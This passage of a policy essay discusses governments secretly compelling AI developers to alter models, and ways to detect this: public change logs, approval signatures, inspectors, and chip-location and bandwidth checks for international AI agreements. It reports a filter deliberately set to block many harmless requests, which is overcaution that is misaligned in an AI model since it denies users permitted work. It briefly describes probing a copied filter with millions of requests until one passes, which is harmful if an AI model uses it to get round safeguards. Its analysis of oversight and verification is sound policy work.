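If a company can't obey secretly and won't obey publicly, it may withdraw the product, as Apple did in Britain with Advanced Data Protection and Levison did with Lavabit. Withdrawal prevents tampering and is hard to hide, but users lose the protection they had. If an AI developer with strong safeguards left a country, its customers would probably move to a competitor, which might be more willing to obey the same government. People who had downloaded a model's weights could keep using them, although they might have no filter.

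A government that depends on a product may not let its supplier leave immediately. In February 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the military six months to phase it out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he demanded that the company "be helpful during this phase out period" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not. Anthropic had already offered to help with a move to another supplier, so nobody tested the threat.

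### The case for state authority

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's appeal. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) summarises AFPI's argument that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the United States. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He says decisions about those operations belong to the people most accountable to voters.

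This is a good argument about models that the military buys for its own use, and Anthropic accepted part of it. In his public refusal, Amodei acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is much weaker as a case for secretly changing a model that the public uses, because voters cannot hold officials accountable for a change they don't know about.

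The argument also applies more strongly to approval signatures than to logs. A log lets the government make any change as long as the entry is public, while approval signatures give the signers a veto. In the seven-signer scheme, three unelected foreigners could block a change that a parliament had voted for. A democracy might reasonably let foreigners witness the log but refuse to let them approve changes.

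An elected government may also have good reasons for secrecy. If officials learn that criminals can use a model to attack hospitals, they may want the developer to fix the weakness before anyone else hears of it. In an investigation, publicity could warn the suspect. A compromise would be to log the change at once, without explanation, and have a judge set a date for publishing the reasons. Without a date, a company might wait as long as Nicholas Merrill, who needed 11 years to win the right to describe his letter in full.

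### Costs and limits of verification

Verification could also protect a developer's bad decisions. A log and a set of signatures can show that everyone is getting the model the developer promised, even if the promise is a poor one. Customers may take "verified" to mean "safe". A developer could also use the approval process as an excuse to delay a correction that a regulator or court had good reason to demand. It would help to limit the signers to checking that a change is public and reaches everyone it is meant to reach, and to leave its merits to courts and legislatures. But those signers would also approve a harmful change if it was public.

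Publication can also help attackers and competitors. Someone with a copy of a filter could privately try millions of requests against it until one got through. But developers can log only a hash of the filter, let auditors test it under a confidentiality agreement, and explain in general terms how it works. For example, Anthropic says it deliberately sets Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests so that a small mistake does not let a dangerous one through. Users can discuss that tradeoff without having the file. Anthropic also disclosed that the new filter from June blocks even more harmless coding requests.

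Classified versions are a harder problem because a foreign intelligence service might use even the date of a log entry to work out when an operation began. A government could keep a closed log for these models and show it to security-cleared inspectors, a court or a legislative committee. These reviewers would all belong to the state that might have ordered the change, but to different parts of it. That separation can matter, as when Judge Lin examined the government's claims about Claude Gov and found little evidence for them. But the public would have to trust people who could not explain what they had seen.

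Detecting coercion may not change anything. When Reddit's warrant canary disappeared, Schneier (2016) noted in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* that the public could not tell whether an order affected one user or millions, or whether Reddit was fighting it. He could not think of anything useful to do. Officials acting under a lawful order may also face no penalty.

A precise record is more useful than a missing canary. If a log shows that a version reached 12 accounts from a certain date, journalists and legislators can ask specific questions. The record may also help people get a court to hear their case. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge by Amnesty International and others to a surveillance law because they could only speculate that the government would intercept their communications. Proof that a user received an altered model might overcome that obstacle, although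 the user could still lose the case. Customers can also leave without waiting for a court, if another developer offers something better.

### When governments check one another

Some of these difficulties would be smaller if the checkers worked for another government, because a state cannot easily gag a foreign state's inspectors. Scher and Thiergart studied how countries such as the United States and China could verify an agreement to limit AI development. They assume that both governments badly want the agreement to work but either might still use all its resources to cheat.

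Their proposals begin with finding the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, none of which needs new technology. Or each chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay before a reply limits how far away the chip can be. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

The countries would then check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run. They could, for example, restrict the connections between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Countries might also agree on a shared behavioural specification,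 under which their models would refuse to help break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

Banerjee and Aarne treat the government instead as the defender of its own country's models. They want teams from American intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security by attacking it, and a centre under the Department of Homeland Security where companies and agencies can share warnings. The attacks could expose weaknesses that a foreign spy would use. The agencies would also learn how each company detects tampering, which would help a government that later wanted to order a change and keep it hidden.

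Foreign inspectors would have different conflicts of interest. Their governments would mostly want to know whether a rival was building something dangerous, and might not care whether it had relaxed a safeguard for a few of its own citizens. An inspector who discovered such a change might keep it secret so their own government could exploit it. A treaty could require inspectors to publish any difference between the model they tested and the one the public receives, but a government that wanted to be able to make secret changes would have little reason to sign.
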